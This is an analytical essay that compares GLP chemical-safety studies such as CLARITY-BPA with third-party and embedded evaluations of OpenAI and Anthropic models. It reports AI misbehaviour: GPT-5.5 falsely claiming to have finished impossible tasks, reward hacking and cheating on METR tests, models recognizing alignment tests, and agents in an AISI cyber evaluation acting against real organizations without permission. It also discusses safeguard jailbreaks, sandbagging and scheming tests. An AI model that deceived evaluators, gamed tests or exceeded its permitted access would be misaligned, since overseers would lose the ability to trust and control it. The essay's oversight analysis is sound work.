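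EHN's *Exposed*, a journalistic investigation, blamed the FDA for insisting on a design that made the study less able to detect harm, although it found no "smoking gun". EHN was not a neutral observer, because its publisher, Environmental Health Sciences, is the organization of vom Saal's co-author Myers. John Bucher, who helped start the programme at NIEHS, was more measured, telling NIEHS that the results suggest guideline studies may not detect every hazard from hormone-disrupting chemicals.

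### A final report without a conclusion

The programme aimed in part to find out whether the universities' measurements would reveal toxicity that a standard study misses. Answering that required considering both sets of results together, which the core report described as outside its scope. In October 2018, Food Safety News' *More data published from BPA study results support the safety of BPA* reported that an integrated report was due in autumn 2019.

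The draft was titled "CLARITY-BPA Final Report", but the National Toxicology Program published it in October 2021 as a "compendium of published findings", which summarizes each paper in turn without trying to reconcile them. Under a disclaimer, each study's authors are solely responsible for the summary of their work, and taking part in the report doesn't imply agreement with the others. NIEHS acknowledged that the authors had not reached a consensus. Some of the scientists had already published their own synthesis, *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* (2020), which the compendium mentions but does not summarize.

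Nobody had the job of reaching an overall conclusion. The programme had a steering committee made up of a representative of each university grant, the head of the core study and officials from both agencies. It could set policy and resolve conflicts, and it had written rules on samples, data and publications. Heindel and colleagues mention no rule on how to combine the results or who would decide if the scientists disagreed. CLARITY-BPA did not have the single final report that a multi-site GLP study has, so it ended up more like a package of separate studies.

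A single author would not necessarily have done better. If the head of the core study had written the conclusion, the university groups would probably have rejected it, and the FDA might have rejected one written by vom Saal. The participants could more usefully have agreed in 2012 on what pattern of results would count as an effect, and appointed outsiders to apply that standard. An external panel of three scientists already existed, but its role was advisory. The participants did at least publish the core data and most of the university data, so that others could try to draw a conclusion.

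Regulators have since reached very different conclusions about BPA. The European Food Safety Authority had to consider the core study for its *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023). It concluded that BPA in food was a health concern and set a tolerable daily intake of 0.0002 μg per kilogram, 12,500 times lower than the smallest dose in CLARITY-BPA. Authorities in North America, Australia and Asia still consider current intakes of up to about 0.5 μg safe, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025).

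Both sides in the European debate have cited the programme. The European Medicines Agency, which disagreed with EFSA, argued that BPA had not affected Th17 immune cells in CLARITY-BPA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (2023), a commentary, pointed out that the programme had not measured Th17 cells. It also claimed that the programme's low-dose findings "fully support" EFSA's limit. That goes too far, because harm at 2.5 μg would be a reason to lower the limit but would not show that it should be 0.0002 μg.

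## GPT-5.5 and its several outside evaluators

CLARITY-BPA divided research on one chemical among many laboratories and ended without a joint conclusion. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similarly divides the outside testing of its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) names five outside organizations that tested GPT-5.5 and gives each a separate passage among OpenAI's own results.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The developer therefore makes its claims first, much as a manufacturer does when it commissions a safety study. The GPT-5.5 card describes other outside help. Red-teamers, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get past the safeguards, sometimes using requests that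 OpenAI had written. A bounty programme lets selected researchers look for flaws in the biological safeguards after release. Cybersecurity advisers considered whether the safeguards would obstruct legitimate security work, and nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on ordinary use.

### Who tested what

The five evaluators did not all test the same version of the model. OpenAI provided several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), some with weakened safeguards to let evaluators see what the model could do.

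| Evaluator | Question | Who wrote the test | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Could the model help someone cause biological harm? | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints with biological filters off, 2 to 9 April |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US government | Could it help with biological or cyber threats to national security? | CAISI, with other US agencies for biology | A "representative" launch checkpoint and one that refused less |
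| Irregular, a security company | How well can it carry out cyberattacks? | Irregular | Version not specified |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK government | How well can it carry out cyberattacks? | AISI | A "representative" launch checkpoint and one that refused less |
| AISI | Can experts get past the cyber safeguards? | AISI devised the attack, OpenAI the requests | A version with safeguards |
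| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Does it deceive, sabotage or deliberately underperform? | Apollo | A "representative" checkpoint of the final model |

The card gives dates only for SecureBio's evaluation, which lasted eight days. The later of the two checkpoints it tested outscored all the human experts on its knowledge tests. Results were less clear on tests that required the model to carry out a task, partly because the model often refused. SecureBio did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around those refusals. CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over a version of the older GPT-5 without refusals. When its experts probed the model for cyber capability, they found a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex. The card gives no scores for CAISI's work.

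The cyber results from the other two evaluators are more detailed. Irregular's harder suite contains 11 long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of them at least once, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. AISI's expert-level tasks test narrower skills. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them within five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, with a margin of 19.8 points.

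AISI also tested GPT-5.5 in a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it once in ten attempts, and the best result by any model was three in ten. At GPT-5.5's success rate, an attacker who could pay for ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. However, the simulated network was weakly defended, and the model started with access to it. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly protected company networks by itself. GPT-5.5 failed on a second range that simulated an industrial control system.

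AISI also tested the cyber safeguards. Its experts took six hours to develop a single method that got the model to answer every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. According to the card, the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity attacks that other red-teamers had found. This is somewhat reassuring, but those attacks were different from AISI's, and the card doesn't name the red-teamers who found them.

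### Did the model know it was a test?

Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It suggested to GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's knowledge or cancel its release. A model sandbagging to prevent this would have aimed for a score below 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6%, and it was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of a related set of tasks.

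But in 52% of the samples from this test, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure was 0% in matching samples without the incentive to do badly. In some samples, the reasoning identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. A model that recognizes the test has a reason to answer honestly, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would behave if it believed the threat.

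The numbers reduce this worry somewhat. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, GPT-5.5 got about 99% of those samples right, assuming every sample counts equally. So the good result doesn't depend on the samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested. However, a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote less often that it was being tested, and according to the news site Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the drop could mean either less awareness or awareness that is harder for evaluators to see.

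Apollo reported one clearly bad result for GPT-5.5, which lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 was also better at sabotage than the earlier models. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

### Who is responsible for the test setup

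A language model only produces text. To attack a simulated network, or cyber range, it needs software that gives it the task, runs its commands and shows it the results. Developers call this software a harness, and it can change the score a good deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work during long tasks. The score can also depend on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. In AISI's cyber range evaluation, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit.

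OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to decide what claim they are testing before they choose a setup. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the best harness and budget a capable user might have. To compare two models, they should use the same setup for both or choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic adversary could. Their report should describe the model, harness, budget and methods, and explain how they checked for misleadingly high or low results.

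By this standard, the passages on CAISI in OpenAI's card, published five weeks earlier, lack detail. They give no budget or harness, so the results are of little use to a reader. National security may be the reason for the omission, and the guidance allows for that. The passage on AISI's cyber tests is better because it gives the token limits and reports that performance kept improving up to them.

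The guidance's best example of why someone has to take charge of the setup comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A time horizon is usually the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model working by itself succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

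Under OpenAI's guidance, the evaluator makes this correction, which seems right, since the evaluator publishes the estimate. But OpenAI supplies part of the setup. It advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those measuring capability to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. It also decides what evaluators can see. Where they need to check for deception or awareness of the test, it gives them records of the model's reasoning, which METR and Apollo have used since GPT-5. An evaluator that received only final answers might have reported 13 hours without knowing that the estimate needed correction.

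A pesticide maker wants a low residue, so an inspector knows which bias to look for. It is less clear which way an AI developer would want to bias such a test. OpenAI sells its models on their abilities and may like a high score, but it may also have to add safeguards if the score is high enough. Its advice on drawing out a model's full ability should raise scores, which a cautious evaluator would want in a test for dangerous capabilities, but the evaluator still has to judge whether a particular success is real.

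That judgement can determine the result. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and said that the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

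In a GLP study, the study plan would specify the scoring method. METR's usual scoring rule serves a similar purpose, and METR was right to also publish the alternatives. But it had no reliable estimate of its own, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A GLP study can similarly rely on the sponsor's analysis of the test item.

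The setup also has to keep the model inside the test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent had acted against real people and organizations without permission. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its account on 4 August. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testers had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits. It blamed test configurations, controls and the models' growing abilities together. By October, AISI had changed the security of its test environment and said that work remained.

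Under GLP, the managers of the test facility would be responsible for a test environment that wasn't fit for the work. AISI in effect accepted that role by investigating and publishing. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer supplies a model with its safeguards off, recommends the settings and leaves another organization to run it. The parties could agree in advance who is responsible, much as a GLP sponsor warns a laboratory about a chemical's hazards before the work begins.

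### A package in the sponsor's own words

GPT-5.5's outside testing resembles a set of separate GLP studies more than a single multi-site study. The card describes no common plan, and none of the five evaluators was responsible for reconciling the results. OpenAI assembled the results and drew the overall conclusions. For instance, it classified GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "High", one level below "Critical", under its own risk framework. An internal OpenAI group then found the cyber safeguards sufficient, based on an internal version of the card's section about them.

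A GLP sponsor would at least have to submit the evaluators' unaltered final reports. The GPT-5.5 card instead summarizes them, mostly in a few paragraphs that begin with phrases such as "Apollo found". To its credit, OpenAI reported some awkward results, including AISI's successful attack on the safeguards and the model's lies about impossible tasks. But a reader with only the summary can't tell what it leaves out.

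Some evaluators publish their own accounts. AISI wrote separately about GPT-5.5. Apollo Research lists its contributions to system cards on its *Scheming research* page, with a sentence or two on what it assessed and found. For a later model, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave its own scores and warned that people could use the model to attack real systems, though not fully hardened ones. A separate report like this lets readers check whether the developer's summary was fair.

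Developers can still have some control over these reports. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that their review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under GLP, a sponsor can comment on a draft, but the study director decides what to sign.

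The lack of a single outside author matters most when one evaluator's finding affects how another's should be interpreted. Apollo's results are relevant to everyone else's because, if GPT-5.5 had been willing to sandbag, AISI's and Irregular's scores might have been too low. Apollo's evidence against sandbagging came from its own tests, and someone would have to judge whether it also holds for a long cyberattack. SecureBio was unsure whether a motivated user could get past the biological safeguards. Red-teamers working on that question got the model itself to fail, and OpenAI reports that a separate filter caught the serious cases. These findings are reasonably consistent, but OpenAI, which sells the model, was the only party that had to put them together.

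The evaluators also tested slightly different versions of the model. SecureBio's checkpoints differed a little from the released model, and it planned to repeat its tests. Most of the others tested a checkpoint that OpenAI called representative. In a multi-site GLP study, the study director would have to consider whether such differences mattered.

AISI's unfinished check of the safeguards is the clearest gap. In a GLP study, the configuration problem would be a deviation. The card records the problem, but there was no study director to decide whether the test needed repeating before the model went on sale.

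Corrections are also less formal than under GLP, which requires a signed amendment. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 system card on 24 April, the day after it was published, and added a note that the new material covered safeguards for developers who build on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which is closer to GLP practice.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's choice of outside tests varies by model. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes AISI evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning, neither of which was in the GPT-5.5 card.

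SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a fuller timetable than the GPT-5.5 card. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio published a summary and the full technical report on 2 December. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations.

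In one of its tests, SecureBio asks the model to help evade the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI responded with an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

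This is better for the public than a test that only documents a fault. In GLP terms, though, the sponsor replaced the test item partway through the study, so somebody has to establish which earlier results still apply. SecureBio handled this sensibly by naming the version behind each result and running its virology test on four versions. All four scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

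AISI published its cyber results on 1 December, two weeks after the release. It had built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of three models with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models broke into the network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.5 had completed an easier range in one of ten attempts.

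AISI also disclosed that it had accidentally given GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the beginning. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this mistake among the limits of the result, along with the disabled safeguards and the absence of a security team watching the network.

Under GLP, the extra access would be a deviation, because nobody intended it. The disabled safeguards were part of the design and would belong in the study plan. The stopped run would also need to be recorded.

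If GPT-5.6 Sol was mistakenly given the same extra access and still failed, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did better. It does weaken the claim that they could break into such a network from the intended starting point, because nobody knows how many of the 12 runs would have succeeded without the error. AISI could find out by repeating the test with the correct access. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, so repeating the test would be far easier than repeating a study that needs another season of tomatoes.

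## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators tested the versions of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI gave them. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

### The pledges of September 2026

The promises followed a series of incidents in which AI models had acted against their developers' intentions. Cotra (2026) recounts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, to improve safety. Some industry leaders had come to think that the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

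Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" for embedding outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as covering the training, evaluation and deployment of their models.

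Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Altman's, because a company can partner with an evaluator without showing it much.

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The companies and the evaluators had to negotiate these terms themselves.

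### Why testing the finished model may be too late

Outside evaluators had usually received the final checkpoint of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Developers often use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on facts about the company that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place the model runs and how staff react to a warning. And a model may recognize a test and behave better because of it, which Apollo had reason to suspect of GPT-5.5.

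Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents such as one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had made the case at greater length in July. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. The paper argues that a schemer escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other situations. A half-trained model might fail one of these conditions and be detected. By the end of training it might meet both, and a tester who saw only the final version would find nothing. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks scheming is probably easier to detect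 during training.

A developer's own corrections can make a model harder to evaluate. If staff notice alarming passages in the model's written reasoning, they may train it on examples of nicer reasoning. After several rounds of this, each done for good reasons, the model may no longer write down what it is doing. Apollo therefore wants developers to record what they saw, what they changed and why, and to show outsiders the record. GLP requires a similar record of corrections to raw data.

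An outsider could test intermediate checkpoints, then inspect the training data and review this record of decisions. The work could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release, but it would expose some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Apollo divides these secrets into training data and algorithms. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect them by having evaluators work on the developer's computers and limiting how much data leaves. An algorithm may fit into a few sentences, and once an evaluator has read them, the developer has little protection except a confidentiality agreement.

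This is a strong argument for earlier access, but it doesn't show that evaluators would know how to use it. Apollo concedes that nobody has yet seen a real schemer emerge, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI models' time horizons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six employees with equipment and a place to work. Anthropic also named Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and said it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

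Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. It says they also need independence, so they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic describes embedding as a substitute for full disclosure, because some of its safety information could help criminals or competitors. It shows that information to the evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions with everyone else.

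METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since October 2025. In March 2026 it published the results of an exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR is funded by donations, not by fees from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Developers do give it access to their models and free use of them. An unfavourable report therefore wouldn't cost METR a fee, as it might a contract laboratory, but Anthropic could still decide not to invite it back.

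Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead its work with Anthropic, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it useful knowledge of how customers use the models, but also a commercial interest in the technology that a nonprofit funded by donations doesn't have.

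METR published its first results from what it calls a "high-access" assessment on 5 November. Anthropic had issued a public report in August on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and METR received the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

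Anthropic's public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could not have known whether the company meant 1.97 or 1.3, and METR could say which only because it had seen the number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the speed-up on well-specified tasks was probably about twofold.

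### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR had evaluated its models before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire works on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model from its internal activity.

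| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring records, and researchers to explain them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run |
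| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and documents that argue the models are safe |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them and find faults | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, a total of two person-years of work. Transluce has six weeks, beginning in early December 2026. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system. In an earlier three-week test, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new weaknesses, which METR described in October.

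OpenAI chose the evaluators, but they had considerable say over the questions. Apollo will investigate four questions that it had published six weeks earlier. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but must stay within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. In its text on METR, OpenAI says that the assessment should look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

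Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Neither Transluce nor its staff take any payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies devices and temporary desks. It also has to approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee.

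A year earlier, OpenAI had said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the result. Its protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally limits how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluated. Paul Wright's moves from Monsanto to IBT and back show why one might be useful.

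Goodfire doesn't fit the pattern very well. Its work for OpenAI may well be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent study of a sponsor's product. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

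### Testing a developer's claims one by one

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Its 2026 paper, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues building more capable models. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

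1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

Each claim requires different evidence. To check the first, an evaluator could search the training transcripts for cases in which the model earned a reward by deceiving its grader. An outside tester can do much of the work on the second with access to the model alone. Checking the third requires the company's own logs. For the fourth, an evaluator might give the model a task it can complete only by reasoning about something forbidden, and see whether the monitoring software raises an alarm.

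A single transcript showing an attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, but the claim is very hard to confirm. Suppose a model has run ten million times inside the company, and evaluators read 3,000 of the transcripts at random and find no attempt. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand contains one, so there could still be almost 10,000 runs that do. Software can search all ten million transcripts, but the result depends on whether the software can detect subversion. That is the fourth claim, so the claims can't be judged entirely separately.

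Fixing the claims in advance, much as in a GLP study plan, should make it harder to write a vague report, because readers will expect an answer on each claim. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo assess all four claims. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. Each report will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, and any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

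Cotra doubted in September that the field was ready for this. She pointed out that AI companies don't normally make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly check, and that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. Apollo has partly dealt with the first problem by writing the claims itself. The second problem remains, so a finding of "no evidence of subversion" could reflect a good model or a poor test.

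### What the developer may remove

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact the evidence for them. The French technology site Clubic put the lack of a veto in its headline, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the evaluators could publish without the company's consent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, because it said the information could help other AI developers go faster.

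This is a believable reason, since METR also works inside OpenAI and competitors can read everything it publishes. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it, which would make it especially useful for other experts to see the data. Brinsa fairly complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence, although METR could at least say what kind of material was missing. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

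OpenAI's terms are similar. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo told readers that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". A paragraph could easily be both confidential and embarrassing, so somebody still has to decide which is the reason OpenAI wants it removed.

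Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because Apollo argues for embedding evaluators partly because models can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside can use them, and the public will learn nothing about such models from Transluce's report. The complete version does go to OpenAI's own overseers on the Safety and Security Committee.

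Apollo calls the right to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of its pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under and how they limited the work. Apollo can also say how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and what difference this made. It will document its conditions using AEF-1, the standard SecureBio used for its report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

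Evaluators could not always count on this. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 made the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own work product confidential, and required OpenAI's written approval before publication. An evaluator bound by those clauses would have needed permission to say that it had been refused something. METR did describe its terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so OpenAI must have allowed it. A right written into the agreement is better, because the evaluator doesn't have to ask for permission again when the findings are bad.

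A GLP sponsor can also press for changes to a draft, but the regulator still receives the whole final report, and inspectors can see the raw data. No regulator has this role in embedded evaluations. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent, but it is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Redaction has one advantage over comments on a draft. An evaluator that is free to mention redactions can show readers where something is missing, whereas readers can't tell from the finished report that a conclusion was softened in draft.

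### Does OpenAI's access match Altman's promise?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Apollo went further, saying by early December that the limits on its pilot were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at the organization Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach any definitive finding.

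The claim that training did not encourage subversion covers the whole training run. Apollo could disprove it by finding an incentive for subversion in one part, but would have to see much more to support it. If Apollo examines the third stretch of the run and finds no such incentive, there may still have been one in the first.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that assessors receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the people responsible for the work. It calls the programme a first phase, and says the pilot provides Apollo with staff support and computing resources as well as models and records. It also presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord.

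Mowshowitz considers that last claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker promise, and hopes he is wrong. He also welcomes the programme, since OpenAI picked credible partners and acted voluntarily.

Both descriptions can be true. An employee at a large company doesn't see everything either, and an evaluator studying one question may not need the source code for another. But an employee who finds something odd in one training run can usually ask a colleague about the previous one. Transluce would have to submit a request, which OpenAI could refuse. Even if OpenAI agreed, its approval might come too late, because Transluce has only six weeks to do the work. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper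 access, although they have not settled the details. That assessment will be a better test of Altman's promise than the pilot, which has only just started.

Anthropic's access looks broader, and METR's report suggests that the evaluators saw a lot of sensitive material. But Anthropic also removed most of the best evidence from the published report. The two may be connected, because an evaluator that sees more secrets will rely on them for more of its reasoning, and so can publish less of that reasoning.

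### Talking to the developer's staff

GLP discourages private conversations between a sponsor and the people doing the study, but embedded evaluation depends on them. Anthropic lists among the benefits of embedding that evaluators can speak directly to employees, observe models during training, and follow decisions about how to build and release them. An engineer can quickly tell an evaluator which of a thousand training files is worth opening, but she can also explain away a worrying result, and an evaluator who has lunch with her every day may be inclined to believe her.

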